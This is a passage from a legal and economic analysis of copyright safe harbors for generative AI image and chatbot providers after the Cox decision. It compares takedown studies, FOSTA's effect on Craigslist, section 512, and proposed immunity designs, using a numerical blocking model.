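The experiment overstates how well the remedy would work in practice. A real dispute body makes errors and takes weeks, and the game had no copyright owner who could be harmed when an unlawful item stayed up. The EU has nevertheless adopted a weaker version of the remedy. Under the Digital Services Act, users can challenge a removal before a certified outside body, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

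Fiala and Husovec give four possible reasons why people rarely complain about removals in real life. The removed material may not be worth the effort. Users may also assume that the platform knows the law better, expect to lose, or fear that the platform will retaliate by showing their work to fewer people. The experiment addressed only the expectation of losing.

### Craigslist and the trafficking law of 2018

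Since 1996, a US statute known as section 230 has protected online services from most claims over what their users post, though not from copyright claims or federal prosecution. In 2018, Congress narrowed it with FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act. FOSTA let victims and state prosecutors bring certain sex-trafficking cases against online services. It also created a federal crime of running such a service with intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases.

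The Senate passed the bill on March 21, 2018. Within two days, Craigslist had closed its American personals section, which carried ordinary dating ads as well as ads for paid sex. It said it couldn't take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services". Reddit banned several forums about escorts in the same week. Both companies acted before the president signed the law on April 11.

Craigslist's closure of its personal ads is the clearest case of a liability rule causing a company to remove lawful material. Craigslist closed the section soon after the law passed and named the law as its reason. The closure also fits Hamdani's account of a host that gets little of the benefit from what it carries. The personal ads were free, so closing the section cost Craigslist little compared with the risk to its paid job and housing ads. Dating services such as Tinder stayed open, because personal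 ads were their whole business. The same difference may help explain why Gemini, for which pictures of Elsa are a tiny part of the service, gave them up after a letter, while Midjourney, which mainly sells pictures, went to court.

FOSTA itself was rarely used. The US Government Accountability Office reported in June 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the new crime only once. The government seized Backpage, the best-known site for sex ads, under older laws five days before the president signed the bill, though the site is often given as an example of FOSTA's effect. Companies therefore reacted to what the statute might mean, well before any court had interpreted it.

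Craigslist's quick reaction to FOSTA probably overstates how fast an AI provider would respond to a new copyright rule, because FOSTA exposed people to prison over trafficking, while copyright law exposes companies to damages over material such as cartoon characters. There is also no good count of how many lawful ads disappeared. And because FOSTA added risk while *Cox* removed it, companies have less reason to respond quickly to *Cox*. Ignoring a new risk may get a company sued, but being slow to drop an unnecessary filter loses it only a little business.

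### From a removed video to a refused prompt

The takedown studies, the maze experiment and FOSTA all support the idea that companies remove lawful material when the law punishes them only for failing to remove unlawful material. This should hold for generative providers too, but the size of the effect may differ, because most requests in the large American sample named pages on sites known for piracy, whereas most people use generators for ordinary purposes.

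Of the earlier services' procedures, appeals transfer least well to generative AI. If YouTube removes a satirical video about *Frozen*, its maker still has the video and can show a lawyer the scenes that make it a parody. Someone whose request for a satirical picture of Elsa is refused has only the prompt and an error message. To decide whether the refusal was right, a reviewer would have to generate the picture, and each attempt might produce a different one. Appeals are more workable when a filter checks finished images, because the provider has the blocked picture and could let someone review it.

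Most refused users would have little reason to appeal, because they have lost a few seconds of work and can reword the request or try another service. In the earlier model, a lawful picture was worth 20 cents to the user, too little to justify filling out even a one-minute form. A complaint rate far below YouTube's 0.51 percent would therefore be normal for an image service, and would be almost no help in judging how accurate its filter was.

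Content ID also lets a copyright owner be paid while the video stays up, an option most generators lack. Without a license that covers generated pictures, a provider can only deliver the picture or refuse it. Some blocking by AI services may reflect missing licenses as much as liability rules, and YouTube's low blocking rate is a poor guide to how often a generator would block under the same law.

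Fiala and Husovec suggest that charities could bring complaints on behalf of users whose individual losses are small. This would work better for generative AI than individual appeals. If a filter refuses ten thousand people a picture of the Grimms' Snow White, they all have the same complaint, and one organization could test the filter, keep the refusals as evidence and argue a single case for all of them.

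## Safe harbors proposed for generative providers

YouTube can host a clip from *Frozen* that a user uploads without owing Disney damages, as long as it meets the conditions of section 512. YouTube's owner, Google, probably can't rely on section 512 when Gemini draws Elsa. Legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed new safe harbors for generative providers, and since *Cox* some members of Congress have wanted to revisit section 512.

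### Does section 512 cover a generated picture?

YouTube relies on subsection (c), which protects a "service provider" from damages for infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user of material" on its system. Applied to a picture of Elsa, most of these phrases cause trouble:

- **"Service provider."** The statute defines this broadly enough to include any provider of online services, so Google and OpenAI qualify.
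- **"By reason of the storage."** Google may keep the picture in the user's account, but Disney's main complaint is that somebody made it. Courts have allowed hosts to do some automatic processing, such as converting uploaded videos to another format. In those cases the users had supplied the videos.
- **"At the direction of a user."** The user directs the service to make a picture, but the model supplies Elsa's face, braid and gown. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* suggests that asking for a new picture is fundamentally different from uploading one for others to see.
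- **"Material."** A host can find and delete a file that a notice identifies. Nobody can point to a picture that no user has requested yet.

The other parts of section 512 fit generative providers even worse. The protection for carrying traffic, for example, applies only if the company doesn't modify the content, but a generator makes new content. A chatbot that searches the web and links to an infringing page might qualify for the protection given to search engines, but only for the link.

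A federal court in California refused to dismiss a case against Amazon, whose algorithms had selected copyrighted material for its site. Henderson, Li, Jurafsky and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models and Fair Use*, note that this ruling doesn't bind other courts, but conclude from it that developers can't count on the section 512 safe harbor. They advise filtering before any notice arrives. Uncertainty about the safe harbor gives providers another reason to block material.

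Section 512 fits a gallery of users' pictures better than it fits image generation. If a Midjourney subscriber posts a picture of Elsa on the Explore page, the service stores the public copy at the subscriber's direction, much as YouTube stores a video. To keep the protection, Midjourney would have to remove the picture after a notice and terminate repeat infringers. The protection would cover only the posted copy, so Disney could still sue over the making of the original. The argument is also weaker if the service publishes pictures by default or its staff choose which ones to feature, as LiveJournal's moderators did with posts.

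Henderson and colleagues think a website that hosts models trained and uploaded by its users could claim the safe harbor more easily than a company that creates and hosts its own model.

Section 230 doesn't protect providers from copyright claims, because Congress excluded "any law pertaining to intellectual property" from it. It might matter for pictures of real people, since state laws often restrict commercial use of a person's name and face. The Ninth Circuit has held that Section 230 can block such state claims, but the Third Circuit has held otherwise. Even in the Ninth Circuit, a provider would have to show that someone else provided the picture. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as its provider, which would seem to include a company whose model generated most of it. At a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that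 poetry written by AI would not be protected.

### Immunity in return for precautions

Henderson and colleagues propose that policymakers either extend section 512 to generative models or create a separate safe harbor for developers that take strong enough precautions. They argue that no precaution can eliminate the risk of infringement. Even a developer that trains only on openly licensed pictures can't verify every license, because people upload works they don't own. Fair use is also too vague for a developer to know in advance which outputs it covers. Protection would depend on the strength of the precautions, so a token filter wouldn't qualify. They also warn against filters that block facts, parodies or short quotations used for commentary.

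The law professor Matthew Sag has listed such precautions. Developers would remove duplicate works from their training data, keep records of where the data came from, and replace characters' names in captions with general descriptions, so that pictures of Snoopy would teach a model about cartoon dogs. Alternatively, a service could refuse prompts that only name a character, such as "Elsa", but accept prompts that combine the character with other ideas, such as Elsa picketing a Disney theme park. This leaves much more room for parody than blocking the name, but it would be easy to evade, since "Elsa on a bicycle" also adds an idea and may still infringe.

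Sag (2026), in *Copyright's Jagged Frontier*, expects courts to reward precautions even without a new statute. Judges have already considered safeguards when deciding whether training was fair use. He reads the cases on volitional conduct as also depending on whether infringement was foreseeable and whether the company took reasonable precautions. He accepts that filters will block lawful expression, but thinks they will lead to licensing, as they did at YouTube, where Content ID has paid copyright owners more than $12 billion. His early examples include the settlements between the AI music services Suno and Udio and the major record labels, and Disney's deal with OpenAI, which has since collapsed and is now weak evidence for his prediction.

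When judges develop a standard this way, a provider learns only after a lawsuit whether its precautions were good enough. On training, Kochetkov contrasts the uniform duties that EU developers know in advance with the precise but scattered rules that American courts produce after litigation.

In *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, Lin and Guan (2025) propose a new section of the Copyright Act that would assign precautions by role. Companies that supply training data would disclose where it came from. Developers would curate the data, reduce memorization and watermark outputs. Companies that run the service would filter, handle complaints and act against repeat infringers. Lin and Guan argue that section 512 was written for passive companies and stable files, whereas several companies share responsibility for an AI output and the service takes part in making it. Dividing the duties suits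 open-weight models fairly well, because the developer wouldn't have to run a filter on other people's computers, but it would suit a small company less well if it had to perform all three roles itself.

### Notice and blocking

Under a notice-and-block rule, a provider would be safe until a copyright owner named a work, and would stay safe if it then blocked outputs that copied the work. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* predicted that courts might adopt something like this on their own, because two decades of section 512 cases have shaped what judges expect of a responsible company. It described three routes to this result:

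1. A court could treat the provider as secondarily liable only for infringement it knows about.
2. A court could find fair use if the provider responds to notices.
3. A court could find the provider liable but order it to block only the works it has been told about.

*Cox* has largely closed the first route but left the other two open. Copyright owners would probably submit whole catalogs, as they do to YouTube, and the provider would have to recognize future images that might each resemble a work in a different way.

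In 2023, law professor Eugene Volokh proposed notice and blocking for false statements that chatbots make about real people. Such statements are easier to block than pictures of Elsa, because a notice that a chatbot wrongly accuses a named professor of fraud concerns one claim about one person, while a notice about Elsa concerns every picture of her that anyone might request.

*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) argues that a copyright-style takedown rule would suffer "transplant rejection" in generative AI. Takedown works by stopping the spread of publicly infringing material, but a chatbot usually answers one person. This is a good argument for leniency toward a parent who prints one picture of Elsa for a child's bedroom. It is less persuasive when the user posts the picture, but the copyright owner can then send a section 512 notice to the website that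 hosts it, which would target the public copy without blocking anyone else's request.

### Dividing liability by fault

Cohen's clean-room proposal, in which the provider pays if a copied work appeared too often in its training data, assumes that the developer uses differential privacy. This training method adds random noise so that no single item can change the model much. It mathematically guarantees that adding or removing one item multiplies the probability of any result by at most about *e*^ε, where ε is a number that sets the limit.

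The guarantee also requires that each copyrighted work be the source of at most one training item, counting adaptations such as fan art. Cohen calls such a dataset "golden." Let β be the chance that a user would copy a protected work while using a model trained without it. If the dataset gives access to *N* copyrighted works, the chance that the user copies any protected work with the real model is at most about *e*^ε × *N* × β.

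With ε = 5 and 20,000 works, the formula multiplies β by about 3 million. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could keep β to about one in a million or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the user's chance of copying is at most 0.3 percent. At one in a million, the bound exceeds 100 percent and so gives no guarantee.

Nobody can measure a particular user's β, so the liability rule depends only on the training data, which experts for both sides could inspect. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and one large enough to train a general model from scratch is hopeless. The rule might therefore protect a small company that adapts an existing model with carefully chosen pictures, although the original model's training data would need the same guarantee. It would give Google almost no protection against claims over a character as widely copied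 as Elsa.

### Licensing and disclosure

A law could also offer a safe harbor to providers that license their training data. A license from Disney already protects a provider against claims by Disney, so the safe harbor would matter mainly for mistakes, such as a stock library that includes a photograph its seller didn't own. Contracts can cover some of that risk, and Cohen suggests that data suppliers could promise to pay if they fail to clean or label the data properly.

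Disclosure is cheaper than licensing but does less to prevent infringement. The EU already requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Kochetkov calls this summary the only routine source of information for copyright owners checking whether a developer respected their wishes, but notes that it is designed for regulators. In the United States, the TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in 2025, would let owners subpoena training records. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the same year, would give developers some immunity in return for disclosure, but only for errors in AI products that professionals such as doctors use.

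Publishing a list of the books used in training doesn't stop a model from reciting them, so full immunity for disclosure would remove a reason to filter outputs. A lower cap on statutory damages might be a more proportionate reward.

### What Congress has considered since Cox

Shira Perlmutter, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, called the Supreme Court's quick treatment of secondary liability in its Cox opinion "shocking," according to Bloomberg Government's *Copyright Head Chides Supreme Court's 'Shocking' Cox Opinion* (2026). In May she told senators that the ruling "left a bit of a hole in the law," Moreno (2026) reported in *Copyright Chief Says Cox Ruling Merits Congressional Action*. At the same hearing, she supported proposals for site blocking and "no-fault" injunctions, according to Robertson (2026) in *US copyright chief backs Congress' site-blocking proposal to counter piracy*.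 A no-fault injunction orders a company to act without finding it liable.

The main bill so far, the DEFEND IP Act, deals with foreign piracy. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ben Cline introduced it in September, with four senators leading it in the Senate, according to Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026). It would let courts direct internet providers to block foreign criminal and piracy sites, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*. The bill would not obviously help Disney against an image that an American service generates for an American user, and it would give the service no immunity.

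The Congressional Research Service lists several options for Congress, including defining "materially contributing" to infringement, setting a statutory standard of knowledge or intent, and making section 512's conditions mandatory for some companies. If Congress restored liability based on knowledge, generative providers would again face much of the pressure to filter that they faced before *Cox*, unless Congress also gave them a safe harbor.

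No-fault injunctions might suit AI generators better than they suit piracy sites. A judge could hear arguments about parody before ordering a service to block one character, and the service would not owe $30,000 in damages if a picture of that character got through. But copyright owners would have to go to court for each order, which few illustrators could afford.

### Four designs in the blocking model

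The earlier model of blocking one character can be used to compare four kinds of safe harbor. The figures are unchanged: 1,000 requests, 1 cent of revenue per picture, 50 cents of harm from each infringing picture, 20 cents of value from each lawful one, and a filter that stops 90 percent of infringing requests and 10 percent of lawful ones. Each safe harbor is assumed to cover both direct and secondary liability for outputs. Under the notice rule, the owner complains after 500 requests, and the service then blocks the name.

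The first two columns of results assume that 20 percent of requests would infringe. Net value is users' benefit from lawful pictures minus the harm to the owner.

| Design | Infringing pictures delivered, of 200 | Lawful pictures delivered, of 800 | Net value if 20 percent infringe | Net value if 60 percent infringe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor, and the service blocks the name | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
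| Full immunity | 200 | 800 | $60 | −$220 |
| Immunity for using the filter | 20 | 720 | $134 | $42 |
| Immunity after notice and blocking | 100 | 400 | $30 | −$110 |
| Immunity for using the filter, with a penalty for wrongful blocking | 20 | 720 | $134 | $42 |

**Full immunity** is the simplest design and the best for small developers and open-weight models, because nobody has to build or maintain anything. It also ends overblocking caused by fear of copyright claims over outputs. But it works poorly when most requests infringe, and *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* calls it unstable because companies could add a generative step to another product just to launder copyrighted works through it.

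Immunity for using a filter removes the risk that a single missed picture leads to a damages award. The service can then use a good but imperfect filter instead of blocking the name, and it earns $7.40 from 740 pictures rather than nothing.

A safe harbor for output filtering works only if the law also limits how many lawful requests a service may refuse. If the rule counted only infringing pictures, a provider could satisfy it by blocking the character's name, and one that charges a flat subscription would have little reason to pay for anything better. Regulators would also need a reliable way to measure mistakes, which current character detectors don't provide.

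Fixed costs make this design hard on small developers. If a filter costs $50,000 a year, a service with 100 million requests pays 0.05 cents per request, but one with a million requests pays 5 cents, five times what it earns from each picture. Open-weight developers can't enforce filtering after release, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the filter. The law could protect developers that release a model with the filter switched on, and require each company that hosts the model to qualify separately.

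**Immunity after notice and blocking** costs a small service almost nothing until the first complaint. In the example, when 20 percent of requests infringe, blocking the name after notice makes matters worse because it stops more valuable lawful pictures than harmful ones. When 60 percent infringe, half of the harm occurs before the notice arrives. If the service responded with the filter instead of blocking the name, net value at 20 percent would rise from $30 to $97.

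The copyright owner has no reason to consider the lawful pictures that a notice would block. Section 512 makes people liable for knowingly false takedown notices, and the Ninth Circuit requires owners to consider fair use before sending one. An owner can consider fair use for an existing video, but not for every picture of Elsa that users will request.

Open-weight developers can't recall a model after a notice, and retraining it for each complaint would be unworkable. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* describes two ways courts could respond. They could protect the release of a model with substantial lawful uses, as the Betamax decision protected the sale of video recorders, or they could decide that the difficulty is no excuse, which would make it very risky to release models trained on unlicensed works. Congress would face the same choice.

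Adding a penalty for wrongful blocking gives the service a reason to prefer the accurate filter. At 5 cents for each lawful request refused, the service would pay $40 if it blocked the name and $4 if it used the filter, which would leave it $3.40 before the cost of running the filter. At 20 cents, the full value of the picture to the user, the service would pay $16 even with the filter. That is more than it earns, so it might raise its prices or stop offering pictures.

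Few users will complain when a service refuses to make a picture worth 20 cents. If only one in 100 does, a penalty for each complaint would have to be $5 to have the same effect as a penalty of 5 cents for each refusal. Few users would appeal a refusal either, and staffing an appeals process would burden a small company. It would be cheaper for a regulator to test each service with requests known to be lawful, such as requests for pictures based on the Grimms' Snow White, and withdraw immunity from services that refuse too many. Appeals hardly matter for open-weight models, because users who dislike the filter can remove it.

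In the United States, penalizing a provider for refusing to generate an image might violate the First Amendment, because in 2024 the Supreme Court treated some of social media companies' choices about what to display as protected expression. Congress could probably defend a limit on refusals more easily if it were a condition of a safe harbor that providers were free to decline.

### Owners' objections and providers' replies

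Copyright owners doubt that companies will take safe harbor conditions seriously. Cox had a policy on repeat infringers but seldom terminated anyone's account. Providers can answer that a new law could test what a service delivers instead of whether it has a policy. Owners would probably accept the principle but dispute the threshold, because a 90 percent standard would still let 20 of 200 infringing pictures through without compensation.

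Owners also object to doing the policing, which is hardest for individual illustrators. Providers reply that only owners know what they own and have licensed. A shared registry would reduce the burden on both sides. Sag has suggested that the Copyright Office could keep one for artists and owners who don't want services to accept their names, or their characters' names, as style prompts. Owners of little-known characters would gain less, since users can describe a character without naming it.

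The strongest objection to a safe harbor is its timing, because copyright owners have just lost most of their contributory claims and it would take away more. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that the major record labels describe *Cox* in public as narrow but know that it has greatly hindered their efforts against piracy. Technology companies see the ruling as worth keeping. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and internet companies, welcomed it for giving online businesses more certainty. Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, replies to Perlmutter that the decision did not "tell ISPs to ignore infringement." Bercu's argument is about internet access providers, and it is harder to make for a company whose own model generates the image.

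### What a secondary-liability safe harbor is worth after Cox

In the blocking model, the service expected to pay $30 in damages and earned $10, so it blocked the character. Suppose that $15 of the $30 came from direct claims, $12 from contributory claims and $3 from vicarious claims. *Cox* removes most of the $12. A safe harbor limited to secondary liability would remove little more than the $3, and the service would still block the character because the $15 in expected damages from direct claims exceeds its $10 in revenue.

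If the direct risk were only $5, the service would expect to pay about $8 after *Cox* and would deliver the pictures even without a safe harbor. Immunity from secondary liability changes the decision only when the service would accept the direct risk alone but not the direct and secondary risks together, for example if the direct risk is $9 and the vicarious risk is $3. These figures are invented, but the result holds for any service whose remaining secondary risk is small.

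A useful safe harbor would therefore have to cover direct liability for generating the picture. Section 512 already protects hosts against direct claims over what they store, so this would not be a radical change in form. Copyright owners would give up much more, however, because direct infringement is the claim they still have after *Cox*.

The value of such a law depends on whether courts decide that the user or the provider makes a generated picture. If it is the user, providers will have little reason to accept filters, audits or penalties in exchange for protection they hardly need. Justice Sotomayor made the same point about section 512 and internet providers. If it is the provider, the protection would be very valuable, and Congress could ask for strict conditions. Providers may be most willing to bargain now, while the question is open.

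Even a safe harbor for direct liability would not cover training, so the largest change would probably come from small services that run other companies' models.
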